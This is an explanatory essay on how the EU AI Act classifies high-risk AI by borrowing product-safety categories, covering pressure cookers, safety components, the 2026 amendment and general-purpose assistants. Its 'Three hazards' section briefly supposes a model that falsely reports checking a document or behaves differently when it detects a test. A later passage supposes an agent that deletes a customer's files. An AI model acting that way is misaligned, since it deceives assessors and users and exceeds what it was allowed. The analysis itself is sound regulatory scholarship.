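# How AI rules borrow risk categories from product law, and which hazards of general-purpose AI they miss

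## How product law sorts risk, and why general-purpose AI is hard to sort

Product safety law sets the rules a manufacturer must meet before selling goods that could injure people or damage property. In the European Union, it consists mostly of separate laws for each kind of product, such as lifts, toys, machinery, medical devices and gas appliances. Several of the first laws on artificial intelligence (AI) build on it, including the AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024. To decide whether an AI system needs close regulation, authorities look at whether it forms part of a regulated product, whether a company sells it for a medical purpose, or whether an existing regulator already oversees its use. This approach suits an AI system that does one job inside one machine, but it works less well for the models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, which can do many jobs and are not sold as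 a regulated type of product.

### How the method works for a pressure cooker

A pressure cooker cooks food quickly because its sealed lid traps steam, which raises the boiling point of the water. If the pot bursts or the lid comes off early, the steam can badly scald anyone nearby. The EU regulates pressure cookers under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/68/EU* (2014), the Pressure Equipment Directive. It applies to equipment with a maximum pressure more than 0.5 bar above that of the surrounding air, and it mentions pressure cookers by name.

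The manufacturer starts from an intended purpose, here cooking food in a kitchen within set limits of pressure and temperature. It then lists the hazards, or possible sources of harm, such as a weak seam, a pot that boils dry and overheats, or a lid that opens too soon. Under the directive, the manufacturer must first remove or reduce each hazard as far as is reasonably practicable, then add protection against what remains, such as a safety valve, and only then warn the user about the rest. It must also consider misuse that it knows of or can clearly foresee. People will try to open the pot early, so a quick-opening lid must have a device that keeps it shut while the pressure or temperature is dangerous.

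The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*), so a hazard alone is not a risk. The hot steam in a cooker is a hazard, for example, but the risk depends on how likely the steam is to escape and how badly it would hurt someone.

Product law sorts products into classes so that riskier ones get stricter checks. Pressure equipment has four categories, in ascending order of hazard. For cookers, the main measure is maximum pressure multiplied by internal volume. AFNOR and UNM's *Guideline B-15* (2016), a note on interpretation from two French standards bodies, sets the upper limit at 50 bar-litres for category I and 200 for category II, provided the pressure in category II does not exceed 32 bar. A six-litre household cooker with a maximum pressure of 1 bar above the surrounding air comes to 6 bar-litres, well within category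 I.

A product's category determines its conformity assessment, the procedure that shows it meets its legal requirements. In category I, the manufacturer normally does the assessment alone. It writes up the risk analysis, runs the tests, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. From category II upwards, a notified body takes part. This is an organisation, often a commercial testing company, that an EU member state has designated to carry out outside assessments.

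Judged by its bar-litres alone, the household cooker would not need outside assessment. But the directive makes an exception and requires every cooker's design to be assessed at category III level or above, for example through an examination of the technical design by a notified body. UNM's *Scope* (2022), a guideline on electric cookers, explains that the pressure hazard "could be high if the design is not adequate". The other requirements stay at the lower level. For example, the manufacturer of a small cooker may carry out the proof test, normally with water at 1.43 times the maximum pressure or more, on a statistical sample instead of on every pot. So even in an old and well-understood sector, the classes are rules of thumb, and legislators overrode the formula where they thought it understated the danger.

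### What counts as general-purpose AI

A general-purpose AI model, such as those in OpenAI's GPT series, can perform many different tasks and be built into many different products. The AI Act's definition, reproduced by the European Commission, covers models that show "significant generality" and can do many different kinds of task well, however the provider markets them. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The definition also mentions training on large amounts of data with self-supervision, in which the model learns by predicting missing parts of its data, such as the next word, without labels from people. *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (2024) lists such training as a condition, but the legal text introduces it with "including where", which makes it look more like the typical case.

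The Act treats models and systems separately. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) describes the model as an essential part of the system, which is the final product that reaches users. ChatGPT is a general-purpose AI system, and the GPT model that produces its answers is a general-purpose AI model. The same model may also be used in a tutoring program, a customer-service tool and a hospital's note-taking software, each from a different company.

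### Where the comparison with a cooker breaks down

The procedure works for the cooker because an engineer can list nearly everything people do with one, including the foolish things, and design for it. A general-purpose model accepts whatever its user types, and a provider's statement of purpose does not limit what the model can do. The AI Act also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. This adds a few entries to the cooker's list, but it is hard to say where the list would stop for a model that can handle almost any task in text.

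Product law also deals mainly with harm caused by failure, such as a split seam or a stuck valve. It covers some dangers of normal operation (the Pressure Equipment Directive mentions hot surfaces), but the emphasis on failure carries over to AI. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give incorrect outputs, loss of function, unstable performance, drift and timing errors as examples of failure or malfunction. A model that answers a dangerous question correctly and completely has not failed in any of these ways.

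AI developers also know less about their products than the directive expects manufacturers to know. It expects a manufacturer to calculate a vessel's strength from documented properties of the material, with margins against every relevant way the vessel could fail. A model's developer cannot work this way. It chooses the data and the training method, trains the model, and then tests it to find out what it can do, and users keep finding more abilities after release. A company that builds its own product on someone else's model knows even less about the model. Yet EU product law holds whoever puts a finished product on the market responsible for all of it, including parts from suppliers.

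Finally, a test result has to remain valid after sale. Approval of a cooker design covers every cooker built to it through years of use, and the directive requires allowances for wear, corrosion and fatigue. By contrast, an AI provider can update a model every few weeks, and a customer can give it new instructions or connect it to email and payment systems. Its output also varies with inputs that no tester tried. The AI Act addresses later changes through the concept of a "substantial modification", a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An update to the model fits that concept fairly well, but it is less clear whether the concept also covers a customer giving an unchanged model new tools.

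*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that product safety standards concentrate on technical measures and so can never enforce sound safety management in AI companies without complementary interventions. This is slightly too strong as a description of product law in general. Under some procedures for riskier pressure equipment, a notified body checks the factory's quality system and visits unannounced, at least twice in the first year of production. But those visits mostly establish whether the manufacturer is still making the product it said it would make, so they would reveal much less about a product that its maker does not fully understand.

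### Three hazards

Dual-use knowledge is information or assistance that has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause mass harm. An explanation of how a virus infects cells is useful to a vaccine researcher and possibly to someone planning an attack. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) describes the biological version as the risk that releasing a model lowers the barriers to developing bioweapons. The victims may never have used the product, and the harm requires another person who intends it. EU product law has generally expected manufacturers to foresee only lawful and readily predictable behaviour. The AI Act's definition of foreseeable misuse omits the word "lawful", so it could cover criminal use.

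Autonomy is the degree to which a system plans and takes actions without a person approving each one. Software that drafts a refund for a clerk to approve has much less autonomy than software that reads the complaint, decides on the refund, logs in to the bank and pays, even if both run on the same model. The danger is that the system does something its user did not want, too quickly or too often for anyone to step in. Autonomy depends partly on the model's skill and partly on the permissions the customer grants, so the provider does not control it alone. The AI Act mentions "varying levels of autonomy" in its definition of an AI system, but as a general feature of such systems, not as a measure of danger.

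Deception is behaviour by a model that gives users or assessors a false picture. A model might report that it has checked a document when it has not, or act differently when it detects a test. Using the term does not require a view on whether a model has intentions. Deception poses a basic problem for product law because conformity assessment treats a product's behaviour in testing as evidence of its behaviour in use. That assumption is reasonable for a cooker, which works the same way on a test bench as in a kitchen.

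### Sectoral triggers and capability triggers

A trigger is the fact that brings something under a rule. A sectoral trigger is a fact taken from existing law, such as being part of a lift or being sold to diagnose disease. The AI Act uses a sectoral trigger when it classes AI as high-risk because it is a safety component of certain regulated products, and US law does so when it treats software as a medical device because of its intended use. A capability trigger is a fact about what a model can do, or a stand-in for it, and applies whatever the model is sold for. The stand-in is usually the amount of computing power used in training. *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* explains that the AI Act uses a compute threshold to separate general-purpose models with systemic risk from the rest. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable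 of these models.

The cooker's rules consider both the kind of product and the harm it could do. The directive covers the pot because it is a pressure cooker, and the bar-litre figure roughly measures the damage the vessel could do if it burst. A capability trigger skips the kind of product and uses only the measurement.

Sectoral triggers have advantages. Companies can usually tell in advance which rules apply to them, regulators have years of experience with the harm in question, and testing laboratories already exist. The same software can also face strict rules in a surgical robot and light ones in a toy that recommends music. But sectoral triggers don't cover dangers that belong to no sector. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023), which examined the AI Act while it was still a draft, points to general product safety law as a "safety net" for systems outside the high-risk class,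 with powers that include recall. Under that law, however, whether a risk is excessive depends on the system's intended purpose and its normal or foreseeable conditions of use, which are hard to bound for general-purpose AI.

A provider cannot escape a capability trigger by rewriting its marketing, but someone has to choose what to measure, and a measure that is easy to read may be a poor guide to danger. Capability triggers can also leave gaps. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* concludes that ESM3, a model of proteins, seems to fall outside the EU's rules for the most capable models despite the biological risk, partly because the Act's wording is ambiguous.

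### How the AI Act came to have both

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 (EU Monitor, *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206*, 2021). The proposal followed the pattern of product safety law and borrowed much of its vocabulary, including intended purpose, conformity assessment, notified bodies and the CE mark, but it aimed to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. The Act still follows that pattern. According to the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, it does not change a product's risk profile but "builds on the sectoral risk classification of regulated products".

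The first draft of the AI Act did not cover general-purpose models, as the commentary in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* notes. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament added them during negotiations. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* attributes the addition to the surprise of large language models in late 2022, and *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* attributes it to a "ChatGPT frenzy". These explanations are a little too simple, because Council drafts had contained a provision on general-purpose systems since late 2021, but ChatGPT certainly increased the pressure to deal with them.

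The definition of general-purpose AI changed as the Act was drafted. According to *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, the Council's version covered systems that their provider intended to perform "generally applicable functions", such as image recognition, question answering and translation. It still depended on the provider's intention, as product law does. In the final text, the chapter on general-purpose models defines them by their characteristics and capabilities, while the Act's product-style rules still depend on what the provider intends.

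Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, was the first substantive amendment to the Act, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It added a clause to the definition of a safety component. It did not change the definitions of risk, intended purpose, foreseeable misuse or general-purpose AI model, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows.

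### Four questions for comparing the rules

Rules as different as a European product directive and an American medical-device statute can be compared by asking the same four questions about each. The answers for the pressure cooker serve as a baseline.

1. What fact brings a system under the rule? For the cooker, it is being a pressure cooker with a maximum pressure above the 0.5 bar limit.
2. Who controls that fact? The manufacturer does, since it designs the pot and specifies the maximum pressure. But it controls the fact only by building a different object. Calling the cooker a saucepan in the brochure would change nothing.
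3. Which harms count? The directive deals with harm that comes from pressure. Electric shock from a plug-in cooker is a matter for electrical safety law.
4. When does the check happen? The main one comes before sale. Afterwards the manufacturer has to correct, withdraw or recall cookers that turn out not to comply, and national authorities can order a recall themselves.

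## When the EU counts AI inside a regulated product as high-risk

The AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, and here the Act follows product law most closely. In both cases, the provider must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, and must show before sale that it has done so.

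### The two conditions in Article 6(1)

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It is a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I to the Act, or a company intends it to be used as a safety component of such a product.
2. That law requires a third-party conformity assessment of the product, which means one involving an outside body.

Each law listed in Annex I defines the products it covers, which include toys, lifts, machinery, radio equipment, pressure equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft. An AI system is a product in its own right when a company sells it separately, it has its own intended purpose, and one of these laws covers it directly. The Machinery Regulation, for example, covers some kinds of software. Otherwise the AI is a component, and it must be a safety component to count as high-risk on this basis. The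 form of delivery makes no difference, so a software update, an add-on or a remote service can also be high-risk, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI.

Those guidelines contain the Commission's most detailed account of Article 6(1). They were due by 2 February 2026, according to *AI Act*, a timeline by the law firm Arendt, but the Commission published the draft only on 19 May. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives 23 June as the end of the consultation, which the Commission later extended to 23 July. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Secure Privacy. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reviewed the Commission's recent work on the Act on 24 November and mentioned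 no final guidelines, so the Commission does not seem to have adopted them yet.

The Commission's guidelines will not be binding, even in their final version. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems* notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities are still likely to follow the Commission's reading until the Court rules.

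### What makes a component a safety component

Under Article 3(14) of the AI Act, a component is a safety component if it performs a safety function for the product, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger people's health and safety, or property. This definition applies whether or not lift law or machinery law would call the same part a safety component.

The safety-function test requires that the AI's intended purpose be to prevent or reduce a risk to people or property. The provider states this purpose in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. The European Commission's examples include detecting a dangerous situation, stopping a machine from starting when it behaves abnormally, and supervising another safety system. Comfort, efficiency and billing do not count. Because the provider writes the statement of purpose, the Commission rates the provider's control over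 this test as high.

For the dangerous-failure test, an assessor looks at how the product is built and works out what would happen if the AI gave a wrong output, responded too late or stopped working. The danger has to be real in that particular product, not just theoretical. The Commission rates the provider's control as lower here, but as with the cooker, changing the product's design can change the result. For example, the provider can add a mechanical cut-off that works whatever the software does, so that a software failure no longer endangers anyone.

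The dangerous-failure test closes most of the loophole left by the safety-function test. Suppose a company sells a camera system that stops a robot when a person comes near, but calls it a productivity tool in its brochure. The system would still be a safety component, because if the system failed, the robot could hit someone.

How a provider markets its AI matters more when a failure would leave people no worse off than they were without it. Software that predicts when a part will wear out has a safety function if the provider sells it to prevent accidents. But if the provider sells it to reduce downtime, and the factory keeps up its ordinary inspections, a missed warning may not endanger anyone who was safe before. The provider could then avoid high-risk status through how it describes the software, although an authority might doubt that the factory would keep inspecting as carefully once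 it had the software.

### When a product needs outside assessment

EU product laws draw their assessment procedures from a common set of modules, labelled A to H. In module A, the manufacturer alone assesses the product. Variants A1 and A2 add outside checks, but only at the production stage. In module B, a notified body examines the design, and a further module then covers production. In module G, a notified body checks an individual product, and in module H it approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system for design and production. Legislators choose modules for each kind of product according to its risk, its complexity and how manufacturers make it.

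The AI Act adopts these choices without adding its own, so its high-risk rule has the strengths and weaknesses of rules that legislators wrote for steel vessels. An AI controller for a household pressure cooker would probably be high-risk, because its failure could let the pressure rise too far and the Pressure Equipment Directive requires an outside assessment of every cooker's design. The same controller in most other category I pressure equipment would not be high-risk, even if its failure could injure someone, because manufacturers can normally assess that equipment themselves.

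Some laws give the manufacturer a choice. Under the rules for certain toys and machines, for example, it may use module A if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a product that meets them is legally presumed to comply with the law. If the manufacturer does not follow them, it must involve a notified body.

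In its draft guidelines, the European Commission says that a manufacturer cannot avoid high-risk status by choosing module A to prove compliance. It argues that the risk class depends on the extra scrutiny the law demands of the product, and that compulsory use of harmonised standards is a form of such scrutiny.

This reading stretches the word "required" a little, because a manufacturer that follows the standards does not have to use an outside body. But if self-assessment removed the high-risk status, part of Article 43(3) would have nothing to apply to. That part allows a manufacturer of a high-risk product to assess itself only if it has also applied standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The recitals of the new Toy Safety Regulation, which state that the manufacturer's choice of procedure should not affect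 the classification, also support the Commission.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms that a manufacturer does not have to hire a notified body merely because its product contains high-risk AI, if the product law lets the manufacturer assess the product itself.

For now, that option is mostly unavailable in practice. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service last updated in October 2026, explains that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard for high-risk AI appeared only in October 2026. It covers the provider's quality management system, not the requirements that a manufacturer must cover with standards to assess itself. Unless the remaining standards or the Commission's own specifications arrive in time, manufacturers that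 want to assess themselves will need a notified body instead.

### Working through the Commission's examples

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission applies the safety-component tests to a range of products. For most of them, it does not work out whether the product needs outside assessment, so AI that counts as a safety component in its examples is not always high-risk.

A robot cell is a work area, often fenced, where an industrial robot works. An AI system can watch the cell through a camera and, when it detects a person, slow or stop the robot. Its stated purpose is to prevent injury, so it passes the safety-function test. The Machinery Regulation lists protective devices that detect people among the products that need stricter assessment, so the system probably meets the second condition too, at least if a company sells it as a separate device. It would then be high-risk, but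 most of the duties that apply to it have come from machinery law since July 2026.

An AI system in a lift might detect obstacles and decide when the doors close. If the provider describes the system's purpose as efficient operation, it has no safety function. But it still meets the dangerous-failure test, because a malfunction could cause the doors to injure a passenger. EU law also requires a notified body's involvement for every lift, so the door controller is high-risk.

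A gas-appliance optimiser adjusts combustion in a household appliance to save energy, which is not a safety purpose. Whether it counts as a safety component depends on the appliance's design. If a bad adjustment could produce carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion, the optimiser is a safety component, and it is high-risk because gas appliances also need outside assessment. If an independent device would shut off the gas in time, the optimiser might not be a safety component. The Commission contrasts it with software that learns a family's habits and schedules the heating, which is not a safety component because its failure leads to a cold house or a higher bill.

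An AI system in a connected toy suggests songs. It has no safety purpose, and a bad suggestion does not endanger anyone. The system fails both tests, so it would not be high-risk even if the toy itself needed assessment by a notified body.

The guidelines also show that one machine can contain some AI that is a safety component and some that is not. An AI system that chooses where to spray chemicals on a field may be a safety component, because it could fail to allow for people nearby. An agricultural drone's AI system for forecasting the harvest normally would not be. For household goods, the Commission expects most AI in televisions, fridges and washing machines to fall outside the definition, but it mentions smart door locks and child locks as possible exceptions.

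In each of these examples, the AI does a narrow job in a known machine, and an engineer can trace a wrong output to a physical result. Article 6(1) works well for this kind of AI.

### A filter that guards a chatbot

Many chatbot companies use a filter, often a second AI model, that checks replies and blocks dangerous ones. Suppose a company says its filter exists to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, which means its purpose is to protect people's health. The Act's definition of a safety component also covers a component "of a product or of an AI system", so the filter seems to be a safety component of the chatbot.

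But the filter is not high-risk under Article 6(1), which requires a safety component of a product covered by an Annex I law. An ordinary website chatbot is not a toy, a lift or any other product on the list, so the filter fails the first condition, no matter how many people rely on it or how serious the consequences if it stops working. The draft guidelines' chapter on products contains no such example, but the wording of the Act hardly supports another reading.

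The answer could change if a toy company put the same chatbot and filter into a talking doll. Toy law, which is listed in Annex I, covers the doll, and a filter that stops it from telling a child to swallow a battery has a safety function. If the doll also falls into a class that needs outside assessment, the filter is high-risk. The model, the filter and the dangerous reply would be the same as on the website. Article 6(1) applies to the filter in the doll because toy law covers the doll. It does not depend on whether a child is at greater risk than an adult using a website, though the child may well be.

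### Products and harms outside the rule

The European Commission says that Article 6(1) does not extend product law to products outside its existing scope, and that the list in Annex I is exhaustive. A new kind of product can come under the rule only if legislators widen one of the listed laws or add another. The Act also adopts each sector's judgement of which products are riskier, as the pressure equipment example shows.

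The dangerous-failure test is also limited to physical injury, illness, property damage and serious harm to mental health, such as trauma that makes everyday tasks difficult. It leaves out purely financial loss, damage to reputation, slightly worse service and inconvenience, unless they come with a safety hazard. Ordering €2,000 of cheese would not make a smart fridge's AI a safety component, but the AI might be one if its failure let food spoil without warning and made people ill.

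The Act aims to protect fundamental rights, and a provider of a high-risk system must consider risks to them. But the definition of a safety component refers only to health, safety and property. If an AI system in a toy responded worse to children with certain accents, that alone would not make it a safety component. If the system was high-risk for some other reason, however, its provider would have to address the problem.

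### The dispute over Annex I

Annex I of the AI Act has two sections. For products in Section A, such as toys and lifts, the provider must meet the Act's requirements as well as the product law. For products in Section B, originally mostly vehicles, aircraft, ships and trains, very little of the Act applies directly. Instead, the EU has to bring the Act's requirements into each sector's rules.

In April 2026, the negotiators working on the amendment disagreed over whether to move products from Section A to Section B. The move would have changed which law set the duties, when they began and how closely they matched the AI Act, but not which AI systems were high-risk.

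Industry argued that the Act duplicated existing work. Under gas-appliance law, a boiler manufacturer already analyses hazards, keeps a technical file, runs a quality system and deals with a notified body. Under Section A, it must also meet the AI Act's requirements on risk management, documentation and quality systems. The two laws may use different terms and standards for similar tasks, and a testing body may need a separate designation for each. The European Parliament and Council accepted part of this argument in the final amendment. In its recitals, they acknowledge that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap, and the amendment lets testing bodies make a single application for both designations where the product law provides for one.

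One objection was that the original Act already let manufacturers avoid much of the duplication. A provider can include AI risks in its existing risk-management process and add the Act's requirements to its quality system. In the guidelines, the European Commission relies on these provisions to argue that companies can comply with both laws within a single framework.

Another objection was that the two laws deal with different problems. According to the amendment's recitals, the AI Act addresses bias, unpredictable behaviour, weak robustness, attacks by outsiders and lack of transparency. Gas-appliance law covers whether a boiler gives off carbon monoxide, but contains much less on whether the training data for its AI controller included all the gas mixtures the boiler will burn.

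A manufacturer could argue that the training data do not matter if the boiler passes its carbon monoxide tests. This argument is good if the boiler's controller behaves in a kitchen as it did in the laboratory, but weaker if the controller may respond unexpectedly to conditions nobody tested. That possibility is a large part of the reason for having separate rules on AI. Industry's complaint is therefore more convincing about the paperwork than about the requirements themselves.

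Timing was also a problem, because the requirements in Section A apply on a fixed date, while those for a sector in Section B depend on new rules for that sector. If those rules arrived late or were weaker, moving a product to Section B would reduce protection even though its AI remained high-risk in name.

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records that the negotiators reached a deal on 6 May and that the member states' representatives confirmed it a week later. The deal moved machinery from Section A to Section B and left the other products in Section A. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC criticised the deal for weakening key protections, while the industry associations CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called it a missed opportunity for deeper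 simplification.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

Besides adding new prohibitions, the amendment changed the test for a safety component, the position of machinery, the treatment of overlapping duties and the timetable. Most of the changes to the safety-component test turn the Commission's reading into law. The definition now states that a component has a safety function when its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The European Parliament and Council also added three paragraphs to Article 6:

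- Article 6(1a) provides that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component.
- Article 6(1b) makes an exception to this. If the failure or malfunction of such a system would endanger health and safety, it is a safety component after all.
- Article 6(1c) deals with products that need outside assessment only because of other risks, such as radio interference that does not affect health or safety. These products no longer meet the second condition in Article 6(1).

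Article 6(1) refers to AI "intended to be used as a safety component", so under the original text the provider of a gas optimiser could have argued that it never intended that use. The new Article 6(1b) makes that argument much harder to rely on when a failure would put people in danger.

But the drafting may have left a small gap. The general definition covers danger to property, while Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. If an optimiser's failure could wreck expensive equipment in an unoccupied building, Article 6(1a) might exclude the optimiser, and Article 6(1b) would not clearly reverse that exclusion. An authority could argue that preventing such damage is a safety matter, so Article 6(1a) never applied. The final guidelines would be a good place to resolve this.

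Article 6(1c) matters most for connected devices, because the Radio Equipment Directive is in Annex I and covers almost anything with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. According to the draft guidelines, manufacturers can assess the safety of radio equipment themselves, without having to follow harmonised standards. A smart speaker with a chatbot might still need a notified body to assess its use of the radio spectrum, but that assessment would no longer count towards classifying its AI as high-risk.

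#### Machinery in Section B

The robot-cell vision system is still classed as high-risk, because Article 6(1) still applies to machinery, but the Act's main duties on providers no longer apply directly. The Act's new article on real-world testing also applies, as do its closing articles, which mostly amend other laws or deal with transition and review. The articles on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test programmes for new AI, will apply once machinery law includes the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

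The Commission must instead write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI are ready, manufacturers can rely on standards or specifications issued under the AI Act.

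This is a stronger safeguard than aviation has. When the Commission makes certain aviation rules, it only has to take the AI Act's requirements into account, whereas for machinery it has to ensure that the new rules reflect them, with a level of protection consistent with the Act. Rules about bias may still get lost, because the delegated acts will add "health and safety requirements", which are not an obvious place for them. The list of provisions that the acts must reflect also omits Article 26, which sets duties for organisations that use high-risk AI, such as the factory that runs the robot. The factory will still have duties under workplace safety law, but these were not written with AI in mind.

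#### Overlapping duties in Section A

The amendment gives narrower relief to products that stayed in Section A. The Commission can limit specific AI Act duties where a product law already gives equal or better protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. It must adopt the necessary delegated acts by 2 August 2027. The duties it can limit include risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, so the power could have large effects. This approach also seems a better way to handle the dispute, because the Commission must compare the laws duty by duty. For example, a boiler manufacturer might keep one technical file for both laws but still have to check its training data.

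#### The new timetable

The rules for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows. Those for the sensitive uses in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by citing late standards and member states that had not yet set up the necessary authorities.

The check takes place before sale, but many products already on the market will be exempt. A high-risk system first sold before August 2028 comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. The recitals apply this cutoff to a system's type and model, not to each unit, so a company that lawfully sells one lift-door controller in July 2028 can keep selling identical controllers for years without meeting the new requirements. The exemption may not last long for frequently updated software.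 That depends on which updates count as a significant change in design, a term the amendment does not define.

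## A general-purpose assistant under the EU's intended-purpose rule

Suppose a company sells a chat assistant and advertises it for "any task". Customers use it to draft emails, summarise reports, fix spreadsheets and plan holidays. The assistant is not part of a lift, a toy or any other product covered by Annex I, so Article 6(1) does not apply to it. Whether it is high-risk depends on Article 6(2), which covers systems whose intended purpose includes one of the uses in Annex III.

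### Intended purpose and the Annex III list

Article 3(12) of the AI Act, which the European Commission reproduces in its draft guidelines, defines intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", in the setting and under the circumstances that the provider describes. As with safety components, the evidence is what the provider says in its manual and other documents, its advertisements and other sales material, and its public statements.

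Reasonably foreseeable misuse, which Article 3(13) defines separately, is always outside the intended purpose. It therefore does not in itself make a system high-risk, as the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor points out. But if a system is high-risk for some other reason, the provider must manage the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use.

Annex III of the AI Act lists eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and vocational training; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Legislators drew up this list for the Act instead of taking it from product law, so it is not a sectoral trigger in the strict sense. But it still sorts systems by their intended use, and no entry depends on how capable a system is.

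Only certain uses within each area count as high-risk. In education, for example, the list covers software that decides admissions or marks students' work at a university, but not a language-learning app that leads to no qualification. The European Commission calls the list exhaustive, although it can add uses through delegated acts and must review the list every year.

Providers classify their own systems before sale, under the authorities' supervision. A system can be high-risk before anyone has used it, and a provider cannot avoid that classification just by requiring a person to make the final decision. Outside assessment is rare even for high-risk systems, because the Act lets providers check their own compliance without a notified body in every area except biometrics.

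### Whether "any task" includes hiring

The Act does not define a product's intended purpose when its provider names no particular purpose. Under paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines, the European Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose if the provider presents the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently limit its use or exclude those high-risk uses. This applies particularly when the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's capabilities. A disclaimer does not exclude a use that the provider's examples or product positioning promote.

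The result for the assistant depends on what its provider publishes, as three versions of the same product show.

**No exclusions.** The website promises help with any task, and none of the documents mentions hiring, grading or credit. The assistant can rank CVs, and a small business with a vacancy might well ask it to. On the Commission's reading, recruitment is therefore part of the intended purpose, so the assistant is high-risk. The same reasoning probably applies to marking exams and judging whether someone can repay a loan. It is less convincing for screening asylum seekers, because few people would expect a consumer assistant to do that. The draft does not explain which of the listed high-risk uses count as intended when the provider doesn't mention them.

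**A bare disclaimer.** The terms of service now forbid high-risk uses, but the website still has a case study about a recruiter who uses the assistant to shortlist candidates twice as fast. This assistant is high-risk because the marketing contradicts the disclaimer. If the company deletes the case study but keeps the "any task" slogan, the assistant's status is less certain. However, the Commission wants limits that are clear, concrete and coherent across all materials, and one clause in the terms of service probably doesn't meet that standard.

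**Consistent exclusions.** The provider drops the slogan and names the uses it excludes, such as ranking applicants, grading students and scoring credit. It repeats the exclusions in the terms, the usage policy, the manual and the sales pages, and removes every template that suggests these uses are allowed. The assistant is then not high-risk. The draft does not require the provider to build in technical blocks on the excluded uses, so the software could be identical in all three versions.

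A provider covered by the first version might try to rely on Article 6(3), which exempts some systems with an Annex III purpose. The exemption applies to systems intended to perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment that someone else will make. It never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate characteristics such as their abilities or behaviour.

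The European Commission's hiring examples show why this exemption is of little use to a general assistant. Software can be exempt if it writes a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has chosen, or does preparatory work such as converting CVs into a common format. It cannot be exempt if it chooses the qualifications itself, or compares CVs with the description and recommends candidates. Producing a list of the top five candidates is high-risk even if the recruiter can overrule it. The assistant will do any of these jobs on request, so its provider can hardly claim that it is intended only for the exempt ones.

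### What the wider reading adds

Paragraph 12 brings many more assistants into the high-risk class, but only through uses already on the list. Those uses involve serious harms. A biased ranking, for example, can keep someone out of work, and the person may never learn why. But none of the list's eight areas includes helping someone make a weapon, acting without permission or misleading a tester. Under paragraph 12, the assistant's abilities matter only as evidence that a listed use is foreseeable.

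The draft mentions AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision. If several agents or components together serve a listed purpose, the Commission treats them as one system, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting a hiring tool into parts that look harmless. An agent that deletes a customer's files while tidying a folder is outside the list, however little supervision it had.

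The guidance on elections suggests that the omission of criminal misuse is partly deliberate. A chatbot that a party builds to win over voters is high-risk, while one that neutrally tells voters where and when to vote is not. The Commission leaves covert foreign interference to other laws, explaining that the AI Act "adopts a product safety approach" and that its election provisions concern systems people use legitimately. Asking for help with a biological weapon is even further from legitimate use.

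High-risk status can still affect the three hazards indirectly. If an assistant is high-risk because it is marketed for hiring, its provider must set up a risk-management process that covers foreseeable misuse, and a diligent provider might include requests about weapons. But this protection depends on how the provider markets the assistant. The provider could end the duty by consistently excluding hiring and the other listed uses, even though the assistant could still provide the same information about pathogens.

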